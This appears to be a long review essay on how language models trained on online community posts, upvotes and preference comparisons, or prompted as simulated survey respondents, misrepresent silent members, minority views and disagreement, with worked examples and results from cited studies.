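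Researchers could also train a second model with a cap on the number of posts from each author. If prolific authors caused the first model's errors, the second should move closer to the survey average that counts each author once. Classifying the posts by stance would also help. If the model matches the posts but none of the survey averages, people probably express different views in their posts than in surveys.

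The main weakness of comparing the model with a survey would be that some members neither post nor answer surveys. Researchers could use the platform's records to check whether respondents and nonrespondents read the forum equally often, but not whether the two groups agree.

Two existing datasets have most of what is needed. Joseph and colleagues have survey answers from people who tweet and from about 7,200 people whose accounts had never tweeted. Some of the silent accounts may be abandoned, however, and privacy rules prevent the researchers from sharing the survey data. Oswald and colleagues also surveyed both silent and active participants in their field experiment, and the anonymized data are public. The experiment produced few comments to train on, but it could serve as a pilot.

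## Models trained on what communities upvote and keep

Many members who never post still vote, so a model trained on votes might represent the typical member better than one trained on posts. On the example forum used earlier, 72% of posts support the proposal but only 41% of members do. Suppose a thread contains one comment for the proposal and one against, and each voter upvotes the comment they agree with. All 10 heavy posters vote, as do 60 of the 90 occasional posters and 90 of the 900 silent members. If the voters in each group have the same mix of views as the whole group, the supporting comment gets 74 of the 160 votes, or 46%. That is much closer to the members' 41% than to the posts' 72%, and it correctly shows that supporters are a minority.

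The correction depends on how many silent members vote. If only 30 did, the comments would tie at 50 votes each, and if fewer did, the supporting comment would win. People may also withhold some upvotes from views they think are unpopular, as the survey by Zhao and colleagues suggests.

### From scores to preference pairs

The Stanford Human Preferences dataset is the best-known collection of votes for training models. It contains 385,000 pairs of comments from 18 subreddits where people ask questions, such as r/askculinary and r/legaladvice. Both comments in a pair reply directly to the same post, and a label records which one Reddit users preferred.

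A comment's score is one plus its upvotes minus its downvotes. Early comments get more exposure, so comparing scores alone would favour them. The dataset therefore includes a pair only if the higher-scoring comment was posted no earlier than the other. For example, if a reply posted at 9:00 scores 40 and one posted at 11:00 scores 60, the pair is included because the later reply scored higher despite having less time. If the scores were reversed, the pair would be excluded because the two-hour head start might alone explain the difference.

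The label records which comment won but gives no weight to the margin, which matters a great deal in training. In the usual method, a model gives each comment a number r, and the probability that people prefer comment A to comment B is

1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B)).

If one kind of comment wins a share s of its pairs against another kind, the best-fitting difference between their numbers is log(s/(1 − s)). On the example forum, recording each of the 160 voters' choices separately would give opponents of the proposal a share of 54% and a difference of only 0.15. But if the researcher adds up the votes first, the opposing comment wins in every thread, so s is 1 and the difference keeps growing for as long as training continues. A chatbot trained to produce high-scoring replies would then oppose the proposal almost every time, although 41% of members support it. Votes can correct a model's estimate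 of which side is larger and still remove most of the smaller side's views from its answers.

Downvotes can remove the smaller side from the data. The Stanford dataset includes only comments with a score of at least 2. If the forum's voters also downvoted the comment they disagreed with, the supporting comment would score 1 + 74 − 86 = −11, and no pair would contain it.

This matters less for the questions the dataset was meant to cover. Its creators chose subreddits where answers have some objective basis, and intended the labels to show which reply is more helpful. A minority view on how to cook rice may simply be bad advice. The included subreddit closest to a forum with competing values is probably r/changemyview, where people debate opinions.

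Popular threads can also dominate the pairs, much as heavy posters dominate text. The dataset includes up to 50 comments from a post, which could yield as many as 1,225 pairs, and its creators suggest training on no more than about five pairs per post. Communities also contribute very different numbers of pairs, with 62,888 from r/askengineers and 3,041 from r/asksocialscience. The creators' larger model, trained partly on these pairs, picked the preferred comment 72.8% of the time. They warn that a model trained on one subreddit will do poorly on an unrelated one, so communities seem to reward different things.

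### How well scores reflect preferences

Comparing posting times can't correct for herding, where people upvote something because others already have. Reddit shows scores publicly, and the Stanford dataset's creators acknowledge that independent votes might have produced different labels.

In *GuessTheKarma*, Glenski, Stoddard and colleagues (2018) measured how much Reddit scores differ from the preferences of people who can't see the scores. Their online game showed players two images from the same subreddit, with titles but without scores, and asked which they preferred. The 2,660 players made 20,674 judgments on 400 pairs, or about 50 per pair. Most players preferred the image with the higher Reddit score in only 68% of pairs. When one image was in the top 5% of its subreddit and the other in the bottom half, the figure rose to nearly 90%.

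Herding may not explain all of the disagreement. Only 28% of those who answered a questionnaire said they paid attention to the subreddit their images came from, so the players may have had different tastes from the original voters. The images also came from subreddits such as r/aww and r/EarthPorn, where people post cute animals and landscapes, so the 68% may not apply to political comments.

When the Stanford researchers trained a model only on cooking pairs where one comment had at least twice the other's score, and limited the pairs per post, it got better at predicting which comment scored higher in pairs with closer scores. This suggests training only on pairs with a large difference in score. But on a forum with competing values, close scores may mean that members disagree. Dropping those pairs would then leave a model with the least information about the questions that most divide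 the community.

Voters also reward good writing, regardless of the opinion expressed. Goyal, Lambert and Chandrasekharan (2026), in *The Language of Approval*, analysed 11 million posts from 100 subreddits, comparing posts made at similar times by users with similar records. A one-standard-deviation increase in readability raised the odds of a high score by about 40%. Framing a post as a broad invitation to discuss, instead of a narrow request for help, had a similar effect. Users with accounts less than 90 days old had about 6% lower odds of a high score than established users. These estimates assume that the researchers accounted for everything else that affects both the writing and the score. If they are roughly right, a model trained on votes learns how to write a popular post as well as which opinions are popular.

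### Who votes, and what they read first

*Consumers and Curators* (Glenski, Pennycuff and Weninger, 2017) provides the most detailed record of individual voting. For the study, 309 registered Reddit users installed a browser extension that logged their clicks, page loads and votes for a year from August 2015. For about half of them, votes made up less than 1% of their activity on the site.

Participants who used Reddit more also cast more votes, although voting made up only a slightly larger share of their activity. An account can upvote a given comment only once, so it can't dominate a single score. But across a whole dataset, frequent visitors influence many more scores than occasional ones. Text gives extra weight to people who write a lot, and using votes shifts some of that weight to people who visit a lot.

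The study can't show how many silent members vote, because the researchers chose not to collect participants' posts or comments. Players of *GuessTheKarma* reported more voting. Of these players, 63% said they voted on posts, but 60% also described themselves as heavy Reddit users. Both groups were volunteers, so neither figure reliably estimates voting among ordinary members. People who read without logging in can't vote at all.

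Many votes also come from people who have seen only a headline. The 309 participants voted on 41,540 posts, 73% of the time without opening the post's content or comments. Among those who voted, 31% looked at the content or comments before less than a fifth of their votes, while 17% did so before at least four-fifths. This is a serious problem for a model trained on which news articles a community upvotes. It matters less for the pairs in the Stanford dataset, because those votes are on comments, whose text is usually on the screen when people vote. Still, voters may not have read the competing replies further down the page.

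Few people see a post before it has any votes. In Glenski and colleagues' logs, participants changed the order of Reddit's posts on only 3% of page loads, and chose to see the newest first on roughly 2%. They were about four times as likely to interact with the first post in a list as with the tenth. If a small group of regulars votes on new posts and the rest of the community votes mostly on the posts those regulars have moved up the page, the final scores partly reflect the regulars' preferences, even when thousands of people have voted.

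Fake accounts can exploit the same process, and can do so more easily when labels record only the winner. On the example forum, the opposing comment leads by 86 votes to 74. Thirteen fake accounts could reverse the label on every such pair by upvoting the supporting comments. A model trained on those pairs would then nearly always support the proposal instead of nearly always opposing it.

### Learning from the replies a community keeps

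Most communities have no ready-made preference pairs. *Density-Guided Response Optimization* (Gerard and Volkova, 2026) proposes a way to create them from replies the community has accepted, meaning those that moderators left up and that members engaged with or kept repeating. The method assumes that the community would prefer a reply that resembles many accepted ones.

First, an encoder turns every reply into a long list of numbers, called an embedding, so that texts with similar meanings have similar lists. It does the same for each reply's context, which may be the original post or the conversation so far. When a new context comes up, the method finds the 150 most similar earlier contexts and collects the replies people gave there. It then calculates how densely those replies cluster around a candidate reply:

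density(x) = (1/150) Σ exp(−‖x − xⱼ‖² / 2σ²).

Here x is the candidate's embedding, the xⱼ are the embeddings of the earlier replies, and σ controls how close a reply must be to add much to the sum. Each earlier reply adds nearly 1 if it is almost identical to the candidate and nearly 0 if it is very different. The method labels the denser of two candidates as preferred, then trains the model on these pairs with direct preference optimization, a form of preference training that needs no separate model to predict scores.

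Gerard and Volkova checked the density measure against votes in seven subreddits from the Stanford dataset. The denser reply had more votes in 57–72% of pairs, depending on the subreddit, compared with 50% for guessing. A model trained on the votes picked the higher-voted reply in 65–80% of pairs. The two were close on r/askhistorians, at 72% and 74%, but far apart on r/asksocialscience, at 64% and 80%. When the researchers used 1,000 random replies from the subreddit for comparison, instead of replies from similar contexts, the density measure's accuracy fell in all seven, to between 49% and 68%.

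For this test, the pool of earlier replies included both the winners and the losers of past votes, and the calculation did not use the votes. The method therefore learns mainly from what people write and favours what they write most often. Suppose the 150 nearest replies on the example forum have the same mix of opinions as its posts, with 108 supporting the proposal and 42 opposing it. If each side's replies form an equally tight cluster, well away from the other side's, a typical supporting reply has about 2.6 times the density of a typical opposing one. The method would label the supporting reply as preferred in every pair, although most members oppose the proposal. A model given ordinary fine-tuning on the same posts would still oppose it in 28% of replies.

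A researcher could restrict the pool to highly upvoted replies, which would give voters more say. But ten similar replies from one author would still add ten times as much density as one reply from somebody else, so the pool would also need a cap on replies per author. The embeddings of "the tax is fair" and "the tax is unfair" may also be close together, because the sentences share a subject and most of their words. It would then be hard to tell from density which opinion is more common.

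Density was more accurate when one comment scored much higher than the other. When pairs were grouped by the ratio of their two scores, the correlation between that ratio and accuracy was 0.48. Gerard and Volkova interpret the ratio as how strongly the community agrees, so the method works worst where members are divided. They recommend explicit human supervision for small, polarized or rapidly changing communities.

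The researchers then trained models for communities without preference labels: eating-disorder communities on Reddit, Twitter and specialist forums, and groups on the Russian-language network VK that documented a conflict. Three language models compared the replies for relevance and authenticity. They chose the density-trained model over one fine-tuned on the same community's text in 53.8% to 57.6% of comparisons, where 50% would mean no difference. They chose it over the original model, which had no community training, in 72% to 81% of comparisons.

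The gain over ordinary fine-tuning is therefore small, and it is in how well a reply fits the conversation and sounds like the community. On 200 examples judged by three experts per community, the language models agreed with the experts' majority about 78% of the time. Community members did not judge the replies.

The method can also go wrong when neither candidate resembles anything the community has accepted. In one example, someone had written about pharmacies that make their own version of the weight-loss drug semaglutide. The method ranked a sentence explaining the keto diet above a question about the drug's shortage, though neither made sense as a reply.

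Gerard and Volkova warn that silent and departed members contribute nothing to the signal, even though a model trained on it may affect them. Moderators and the most active members have more influence over what stays up, and coordinated groups can manipulate it. They also say that acceptance shouldn't count as endorsement or consent. A forum may keep a rude comment because its moderators were asleep, or because members have given up reporting rude comments.

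### How well models predict votes

A model must recognize what a community's voters like before it can represent them. In *VASTU*, Goyal and colleagues tested this on 5,000 comments from each of 15 subreddits, including r/socialism, r/AskHistorians and r/2007scape, a gaming forum. Half the comments scored in the top 5% of their subreddit and half in the bottom 70%. The comments dated from May 2016 to February 2017, and the researchers left out any that moderators or their authors had removed.

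The measure of success was AUROC, the probability that a model ranks a randomly chosen high-scoring comment above a randomly chosen low-scoring one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. Small text classifiers, each trained on a single subreddit's votes, did best, with an average of 0.74. The best result from prompting a model without training it was 0.62, from OpenAI's GPT-4o when the prompt included a description of the subreddit and the comment being replied to.

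Some of that difference probably comes from the format of the answers. The classifiers gave each comment a probability, while GPT-4o could only output "high" or "low", so it couldn't rank comments finely. A fairer comparison is with Google's Gemma 3, a much smaller model that the researchers fine-tuned to give the same two answers. With the same context it reached 0.71, so training on votes still helped considerably. The prompted models were all older OpenAI models, and newer ones may do better.

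With simple prompts, the language models missed more than 80% of the comments that communities had rated highly. They often rejected short, witty or mildly profane comments, and in gaming forums they dismissed in-jokes as irrelevant. The wording of the prompts may have made this worse. They asked whether a comment was in the top 5% of its subreddit, which implies that the answer should be "no" 95% of the time, but half of the comments in the test were in the top 5%.

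It is less clear how much of what the classifiers learned was specific to a community. The best type of classifier scored 0.73 when trained on all 15 subreddits together, only 0.01 below the average for versions trained on individual subreddits, so most of what it learned may be what Reddit users in general reward. The low-scoring comments could also include many that few people saw, so a classifier might partly learn which comments arrive late in a thread. Goyal and colleagues acknowledge that timing, visibility and bandwagon effects influence comments' scores.

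Predicting reactions to particular events is harder still. Wen and colleagues collected 9,947 top-voted comments on 2,166 articles for CARE, the benchmark behind their pandemic-news comparison. They used GPT-5 to label the tone of each comment, then grouped the tones into positive, negative, and neutral or mixed attitudes. Comments written by two Gemini models matched the community's attitude to an article 59–63% of the time, depending on the model and prompt, compared with 40% for tones chosen at random.

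The most upvoted comment under each article matched the community's overall attitude only 68% of the time, so it often poorly represented the other comments that voters liked. A model trained to imitate top comments could learn to write what voters like best and still misrepresent the range of comments they approve of.

Giving the models more information about a community improved their imitation of some communities and worsened it for others. When Wen and colleagues added the subreddit's name and description and told Gemini 2.5 Pro to reason step by step, its tone matched real comments better in 71 subreddits and worse in 103. With the newer Gemini 3.1 Pro, the match improved in 88 subreddits and worsened in 88. The researchers did not try to explain which communities had worse results, so a developer can't assume that a prompt that works for one forum will work for another.

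## What simulated survey respondents show about portraits of groups

Few researchers have compared a community-tuned model with a survey of the community, but many have compared language models with surveys of larger groups, such as Americans of a given age and party. They usually prompt the model with a description of a person rather than train it on the group's posts. Their results show how a model's portrait of a group can fail and which tests detect the failure, but not how often community-tuned models fail.

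A portrait of a group can get the average wrong, for example by putting support for a tax at 72% when the real figure is 41%. It can also show too little disagreement, or give simulated individuals combinations of views that hardly any real member holds. A model can make one of these errors without the others, so researchers need to test for each separately.

### How silicon sampling works

In silicon sampling, researchers take the people who answered a real survey, write a short description of each, and have a model answer as that person would. *Out of One, Many* introduced the method with GPT-3. Without a description, a model's answers mostly reflect whoever wrote its training text, so the researchers took the mix of people from the survey instead. If V is a vote and B is a description, then

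P(V) = Σ P(V | B) × P(B), summed over all descriptions.

The survey gives P(B), the share of the population that fits each description, and the model gives P(V | B), the probability that someone who fits it votes a certain way.

Simulating survey respondents has the same weakness as letting a forum's occasional posters stand in for its silent members. The survey sets how many young women are in the sample, but the model learned what young women think mainly from those who write online. In Axios' *Social scientists look to AI models to study human behavior* (2023), the psychologist Igor Grossmann similarly says that models leave out people who are less vocal or don't use social media.

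The method therefore depends on algorithmic fidelity, for which the paper sets four criteria. Readers shouldn't be able to tell the model's answers from human ones (a "social science Turing test"). They should be able to infer from the answers what kind of person the prompt described (backward continuity). The answers should follow naturally from the description (forward continuity). The relationships between people's views, backgrounds and behaviour should match those in human data (pattern correspondence).

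GPT-3 did well on the first criterion. Human judges thought people had written 61.2% of its short descriptions of Democrats and Republicans, compared with 61.7% of the descriptions people had actually written. A model can still misrepresent a group's opinions in text that passes as human-written.

The voting study was a better test of opinions. Given a description of each participant in the American National Election Studies, GPT-3 completed the sentence "In 2016, I voted for" and its equivalents for 2012 and 2020. Its average probability of a Republican vote was 43.2% for 2016, when 47.7% of participants reported voting Republican, and 47.2% for 2020, when 41.2% did. The correlation between predicted and reported votes was at least 0.90 in each year, but the predictions were poor for independents who leaned towards neither party. The descriptions included each person's party and ideology,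 which make a vote fairly easy to predict.

### Wrong averages

Models do best at predicting averages, especially the difference between two averages. *LLM Social Simulations Are a Promising Research Method* (2025) cites a test in which GPT-4 predicted 91% of the variation in average effects across 70 experiments, after a statistical adjustment.

Simulated respondents are less accurate on opinions. Lam, Voo and Ma (2026), in *The conditional superiority of fast silicon sampling*, used OpenAI's GPT-5.4 to imitate 2,012 people in Singapore who had answered the World Values Survey, an international survey of beliefs. The prompts gave 14 details about each person, including age, religion and job. Across 27 questions on immigration and ethics, the model's averages were wrong by about 0.4 standard deviations.

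Some errors were much larger. One question asked whether immigration gives asylum to political refugees, with answers from 0 (disagree) to 2 (agree). The real average was 0.52, so most people disagreed. The model's average was 1.76 when the researchers asked the questions in separate batches, and 1.30 when they put the whole questionnaire in one prompt. The single prompt, which they call "fast" sampling, was slightly more accurate overall, took 3 seconds per simulated person instead of 20, and cost half as much.

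Describing simulated respondents in more detail can make their average answer worse. Li, Li and Qiu (2025), in *ChatGPT is not A Man but Das Man*, asked GPT-4 and three sizes of Llama 3.1 about abortion and unauthorized immigration. They began with no description, then added sex, race, education and religion one at a time. At each step they combined the subgroups' answers, weighted by the subgroups' real sizes. In a survey of real people, the total stays the same however finely a researcher divides the respondents.

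When the description stopped at education, the most common answer from GPT-4 and the largest Llama was that a woman should always be able to obtain an abortion, which about half of the survey's respondents chose. When the researchers added religion, the most common answer was that the law should permit abortion only in cases of rape, incest or danger to the woman's life, which 23% of respondents chose. Religion seems to have nearly determined the models' answers, though many religious Americans support legal abortion.

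That looks like a stereotype, possibly one held by outsiders. In *Large language models that replace human participants can harmfully misportray and flatten identity groups*, Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson (2025) warn that models may portray a group as outsiders see it, not as its members see themselves. This is plausible because much of the writing about groups such as Catholics or gun owners is by people outside the group, and the text often doesn't reveal whether the writer belongs to it.

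Community-tuned models have an advantage here, because members wrote the posts they are trained on. A model prompted with only a forum's name relies on its earlier training data, and the forum's critics may have written much of what that data contains about the forum. If fine-tuning shifts a model only partway towards the members' posts, some of the critics' portrayal could remain.

### Too little disagreement

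Li and colleagues also measured how often a subgroup's simulated members nearly all agreed. They divided 6,475 survey respondents into 395 subgroups by sex, race, education and religion. In about 40% of the subgroups, more than 95% of the real people gave the same answer on abortion. For GPT-4 and the largest Llama, the share of subgroups with such agreement was about 80%. On immigration, that share was about 30% for real people and close to 100% for every model except the smallest Llama.

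The figures for real respondents probably overstate how much people agree. The subgroups averaged 16 respondents, and many must have had only one or two, who can easily agree by chance. The models' answers are therefore probably even more uniform, relative to people's, than the comparison suggests. However, the two smaller Llamas were close to the human figure on abortion, so extreme uniformity isn't inevitable.

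The researchers suggest that models exaggerate majorities because training rewards accuracy. Suppose 60% of a group supports a proposal, and a model has to guess a random member's view. It will be right 60% of the time if it always guesses "support", but only 52% of the time (0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4) if it matches the group by guessing "support" 60% of the time.

But pre-training and ordinary fine-tuning minimize the logarithmic loss described earlier, which favours matching the real proportions. In the same group, a model that gives "support" a probability of 60% has an average loss of 0.67, while one that gives it 99% has an average loss of 1.85. The researchers' explanation fits better with the later training that turns a model into an assistant, which often rewards a single best answer. All the models they tested had gone through such training.

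If that is the cause, ordinary fine-tuning on a community's posts should restore some of the missing disagreement, as long as it changes the model enough. Training on which comment won a vote would probably reduce disagreement further.

Some of the uniformity could also come from the method. Li and colleagues used the models' internal probabilities for each option rather than written answers. Nicole Meister, a researcher quoted by Stanford (2025), says these probabilities are not very similar to the distribution of human answers.

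Lam and colleagues collected written answers at a temperature of 1, and the model's answers still varied less than people's on every question. On average, their standard deviation was 24% of the human figure with separate batches and 23% with a single prompt. On benefits fraud, every simulated person chose 1 out of 10, meaning "never justifiable", while the real average was 2.51. The model came closest to the human spread on homosexuality, with about two-thirds of the real standard deviation, perhaps because its training text describes the subject as controversial in Singapore.

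A model can also show a realistic amount of disagreement overall but distribute it wrongly among respondents. *Answering the persona, not the person* (Suchecki and Florès, 2026) matched simulated respondents to 14,000 real people from 28 countries in the European Social Survey. Each simulated respondent's description had 31 details, including 21 about personal values. The paper then calculated how much of the variation in answers to 15 other questions these details could predict.

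| Share of the total variation in human answers | Real people | Gemini 2.5 Flash | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predictable from the description | 19% | 62% | 47% |
| Not predictable from the description | 81% | 26% | 15% |
| Total | 100% | 87% | 62% |

Gemini's answers varied almost as much as people's. But most of its variation was between people with different descriptions, while most of the human variation was among people whose descriptions predicted the same answer. Part of that human variation is random error, since people don't always give the same answer twice, but the result held when the researchers assumed that human answers were much less reliable. They also ran Gemini at temperature zero, which removes nearly all variation between repeated answers. GPT-5-mini wasn't restricted to temperature zero, yet asking it the same questions three times added variation equal to only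 12% of the human variation that the descriptions didn't explain.

The models also relied heavily on whichever detail was closest in meaning to the question. That may be why adding religion changed the abortion answers so much in the study by Li and colleagues.

A prompt that names an online forum gives every member the same description, and these models are worst at reproducing disagreement among people who share a description. Adding each member's age and job would create more variation, but much of it would follow stereotypes.

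### Wrong combinations of views

A model can match a group's average answer and amount of disagreement on every question without simulating one realistic person. Suppose a forum's members answer three yes-or-no questions. A quarter say no to everything, and the rest say yes to exactly two questions, split equally among the three possible pairs. Among the simulated members, a quarter say yes to everything, and the rest say yes to exactly one question, again split equally. Both groups divide evenly on every question, but no simulated member gives the same three answers as any real member.

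In both groups, each question gets 50% support, and a quarter of people say yes to both questions in any pair. A researcher who checked only the totals and the correlations between pairs of questions would therefore find a perfect match, even though no simulated member gives the same three answers as any real member.

Even two real people seldom give identical answers to a long questionnaire, so a useful test has to measure how similar people's answers are. Kumagae and Kaneko (2026), in *Silicon Samples Match the Answers but Not the Respondents*, propose a measure called the respondent coverage gap. For each real person, they find the simulated person with the most similar full set of answers and measure the distance between the two sets. They then take the distance within which 95% of real people have a simulated match and divide it by the same distance calculated between real people.

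Suppose a questionnaire has ten yes-or-no questions, and 95% of members have another member who differs from them on at most two answers. If 95% of real members have a simulated member that close only when the limit is raised to three answers, the gap is 3/2, or 1.5. A gap of 1 means that the simulated members cover the group as well as a second sample of real people would.

Kumagae and Kaneko drew 100 questions from each of two surveys, the US part of the World Values Survey and the 2024 American National Election Studies. They tested six models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.4-nano, Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and Meta's Llama 3.3 70B. The models imitated people from hundreds of descriptions, each with up to eight details. For each description, the researchers compared 100 simulated people with 100 real ones. The prompts included up to three of a simulated person's earlier answers to help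 keep the answers consistent.

| Source of the respondents | World Values Survey | Election survey |
|---|---|---|
| Another sample of real people | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Copula | 1.04 | 1.09 |
| Six models, after correcting their answer totals | 1.13–1.15 | 1.18–1.23 |
| Independent draws from the real answer totals | 1.16 | 1.25 |
| Six models | 1.20–1.28 | 1.28–1.37 |

The independent draws ignore how a person's answers are related. If 60% of people support a tax and 30% want stricter moderation, each artificial person has a 60% chance of supporting the tax and a separate 30% chance of wanting stricter moderation. These artificial people covered the real ones better than any of the six models did. The copula, a statistical method, keeps the same percentages and also reproduces how strongly each pair of answers goes together. The comparison favours both methods because the researchers fitted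 them to the same people the simulations were meant to match, while the models had only the descriptions.

Correcting the models' totals removed about 30% to 50% of their excess over 1. Most of the rest probably came from how the models combined answers. With correct totals, the models did slightly better than independent draws, so they had learned something about which views go together, but much less than the copula had.

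The models also failed in different ways. Llama's simulated people were too similar to common types of respondent, so unusual real respondents had no close match. On the election survey, GPT-5.4-nano and two other models instead produced simulated people unlike any real respondent.

Generating more simulated people was an inefficient way to reduce the gaps. With 10,000 simulated people for every 100 real ones, the three models tested at that size still had gaps of 1.09 to 1.13 on the World Values Survey, while independent draws reached 1.00. Better models and fuller prompts helped more. Some configurations, including the larger GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro on the election survey, matched independent draws or had slightly smaller gaps, but none did as well as the copula. Kumagae and Kaneko did not test models fine-tuned on survey answers.

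The results from Singapore support the same conclusion. Lam and colleagues calculated how strongly each pair of answers was associated among simulated respondents, and compared these associations with those among real people. With the better of the two methods, the correlation between the two sets of associations was 0.42 for immigration and 0.69 for ethics. When they resampled the real respondents instead, it was above 0.99.

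Community-tuned models could have more trouble with combinations of opinions because of how researchers usually prepare the posts. If every comment is a separate document, as in the work by He and colleagues, nothing connects a member's comment on taxes to the same member's comment on moderation. The model can learn how common each opinion is without learning which people hold both. Even an ideal model trained this way would behave much like the independent draws if a researcher asked each question in a new session. Putting all of an author's posts in one document would keep the connection, but only for people who write about several subjects.

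### How analysts' choices change the result

A researcher running any of these tests has to choose a model, a temperature, a prompt format and how much to say about each person. In *The threat of analytic flexibility in using large language models*, Cummins (2025) tried 66 combinations of these choices on the third study from *Out of One, Many*, which had tested pattern correspondence. He used 500 of the original respondents. Of the 66 combinations, 53 produced enough usable answers to analyse.

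The original GPT-3 results correlated at 0.72 with the pattern of associations among real people. In the new runs, the correlation ranged from 0.23 to 0.84, with a median of 0.58. Some combinations left very few complete respondents, but among combinations with at least 100, the range was still 0.23 to 0.78. The best result came from GPT-3.5, an old model, at a temperature of 1.5. The results varied enough that an enthusiast and a sceptic could each have made reasonable choices and published opposite conclusions.

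Cummins also tried 252 combinations on a smaller problem, using data from 85 people who had completed questionnaires on whether the world is just and on their gut feelings about Black and white Americans. The correlation between the two questionnaires was 0.26 among the real people and ranged from −0.40 to 0.78 among the simulated ones. With GPT-3.5 and one particular prompt, raising the temperature from 1 to 1.5 changed the correlation from 0.24 to −0.18. The real correlation is also uncertain because the sample is so small. When Cummins split the 85 people into halves, the correlation in one half predicted the correlation in the other only slightly better than a typical simulation did.

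Combinations that did well on one task often did poorly on another. Those that ranked people more accurately on belief in a just world tended to be worse at estimating the correlation between the two questionnaires. A developer therefore can't assume that settings that reproduce a community's average opinion will also reproduce its disagreements or the way its members' views go together.

Community-tuned models can have the same problem, since prompt wording alone moved CommunityLM's score from about 85% to 97%. Cummins recommends deciding in advance what the simulation has to get right, choosing the settings with one part of the human data, and testing them on the rest. When he tried this with the 500 survey respondents, the best settings scored 0.88 on the first half and 0.80 on the second. With the 85 people, the best settings were almost exactly right on the first half, but on the second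 they gave a correlation of −0.02 when the real one was 0.36. A survey of a few dozen forum members would probably be too small for choosing the settings reliably.

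## Collecting preferences that represent the members

Like posts, preference data can give too much weight to the most active contributors. Suppose 100 raters compare two kinds of answer, A and B. Five of them make 1,000 comparisons each and prefer A 90% of the time. The other 95 make 20 each and prefer A 40% of the time. Of the 6,900 comparisons, 4,500 + 760 = 5,260 favour A, which is 76.2%. Giving each rater equal weight lowers the figure to (5 × 90% + 95 × 40%) / 100 = 42.5%.

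This volume gap of almost 34 points reverses which answer a model learns to score higher. Under the earlier formula for models trained on votes, A scores 1.17 higher than B if the researcher pools the comparisons, and 0.30 lower if the researcher counts each rater once. A chatbot trained to produce high-scoring answers would nearly always give A in the first case and B in the second.

Real preference data can be this lopsided. In 2022 the AI company Anthropic released a widely used dataset of about 169,000 comparisons. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025) reports that 115 people made the comparisons but 28 of them made most, so those 28 must have averaged at least three times as many as the others. Recent figures for today's assistants are hard to find, so it is unclear whether a few raters still have this much influence.

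### How preference training combines raters

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (*Distributional Preference Learning*, 2023) proved that standard preference training ranks answers by a voting rule called Borda count. An answer's Borda count is the average probability that a rater prefers it to another answer. The proof assumes that raters compare every pair of answers equally often. It also treats the rater's identity as "hidden context", meaning that it affects the judgments but is not part of the model's input.

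With two answers, the Borda count is the share of comparisons each one wins. With three, the answer with the highest count may not be the majority's favourite. Suppose 55% of raters rank the answers A, B, C and 45% rank them B, C, A. Most raters prefer A to either alternative, so A's Borda count is 0.55. But everyone prefers B to C, so B's count is (0.45 + 1)/2 = 0.725, and the model learns to favour B.

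That may be a reasonable compromise, since nobody ranks B last. But it also gives raters a reason to lie, as Siththaranjan and colleagues point out. If A's supporters pretend that B is their least favourite, B's count falls to 0.45, C's rises to 0.50, and A wins.

Each comparison counts as one vote, so raters who make more comparisons get more votes. In the 100-rater example, each of the five prolific raters has 50 times as many votes as each of the other 95.

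Borda counts also don't measure how much an answer matters to people. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a college-admissions chatbot that learns from its customers, most of whom have high incomes. Most customers would rather not read about Pell Grants, which help low-income students in the United States pay for college, so the chatbot learns to mention them less. This slightly improves the answers for most customers, but the others could lose their chance of affording college. Counting each customer once would not help, because low-income students would still be outnumbered.

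Some recent work tries to give each opinion a share of the model's answers instead of choosing one winner. *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (Kim, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) looks for the rival answer that each answer does worst against.

Anyone whose favourite is A prefers A to every other answer, so the share who prefer A to its strongest rival is an upper limit on the share whose favourite is A. The method gives each answer a probability in proportion to this limit. In the three-answer example, the limits are 55% for A, 45% for B and zero for C, so the model gives A 55% of the time and B 45%, exactly matching the shares of raters who favour each. The match is usually less exact, because different sets of rankings can produce the same pairwise results.

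Kim and colleagues tested the method on 1,297 people's rankings of 20 films. A perfectly proportional method would choose each film with a probability equal to the share of people who ranked it first. The new method gave every film at least 49% of that probability, whereas standard training gave no probability to at least one film that some people ranked first. But people preferred the new method's choices to a random film only 60% of the time, compared with 78% for standard training. The improvement in proportionality was much smaller when the researchers fine-tuned a language model on general instructions, partly because they had to use another model to classify its responses.

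The result of proportional training still depends on who supplied the comparisons. A model trained this way on the pooled data from the 100 raters would produce A 76% of the time.

### Three ways to correct the sample

To see what different corrections can do, suppose the 100 raters are volunteers from a forum where 35% of members prefer A. Half of the members are newcomers, of whom 30% prefer A, and the other half are long-standing members, of whom 40% do. Of the raters, 25 are newcomers, who choose A 35% of the time on average, and 75 are long-standing members, who choose it 45% of the time.

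| Method | Estimated preference for A | What the researcher needs to know |
|---|---|---|
| Pool all comparisons | 76.2% | Nothing about the raters |
| Count each rater once | 42.5% | Who made each comparison |
| Also give newcomers half of the weight | 40% | Which raters are newcomers, and newcomers' share of the membership |
| Invite members at random and pay them | 37% | A list of all members, including silent ones |

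**Counting each rater once** closes the volume gap. The caps and weights described earlier for posts would do this. They require no information about the membership, only a code identifying each rater. Anthropic's public dataset has no such codes, so nobody can apply this correction to it.

Without rater codes, a researcher can still find where judgments conflict. Siththaranjan and colleagues trained a model to predict a range of scores for each answer instead of a single one. They tested it on Anthropic's data, in which some raters judged helpfulness and others harmlessness. Differences between the answers explained 89% of the variation in the predicted scores for helpfulness alone and 77% for harmlessness alone, but only 53% when the researchers combined the two sets without labels. On a forum, a researcher could use a similar drop to detect that raters disagree, but not to tell which side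 has more members.

Limiting each person's contribution while collecting the data is simpler. For *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) asked each participant for six conversations. The median participant made 19 comparisons and the average was 18, so a few prolific raters can't have dominated the data.

**Weighting to known characteristics** closes part of the silence gap. If newcomers get half the weight, to match their share of the membership, the estimate is 0.5 × 45% + 0.5 × 35% = 40%. This estimate is still five points too high because, in both groups, volunteers like A more than other members do.

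How well weighting works depends on which characteristics are known for the membership as a whole. A platform records how old each account is and how often its owner visits. But in the field experiment by Oswald and colleagues, silent participants differed from active ones in how toxic they found the discussion, not in age or sex. Weighting a forum's raters by age and sex would therefore probably do little to make up for the missing views of silent members. Weighting them by how hostile they find the forum might do more, but platforms don't record how many members find it hostile.

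Using more characteristics also leaves fewer raters in each group. Dividing the 100 raters by account age, visiting habits and country could leave some groups with one or two people, whose answers would represent hundreds of members.

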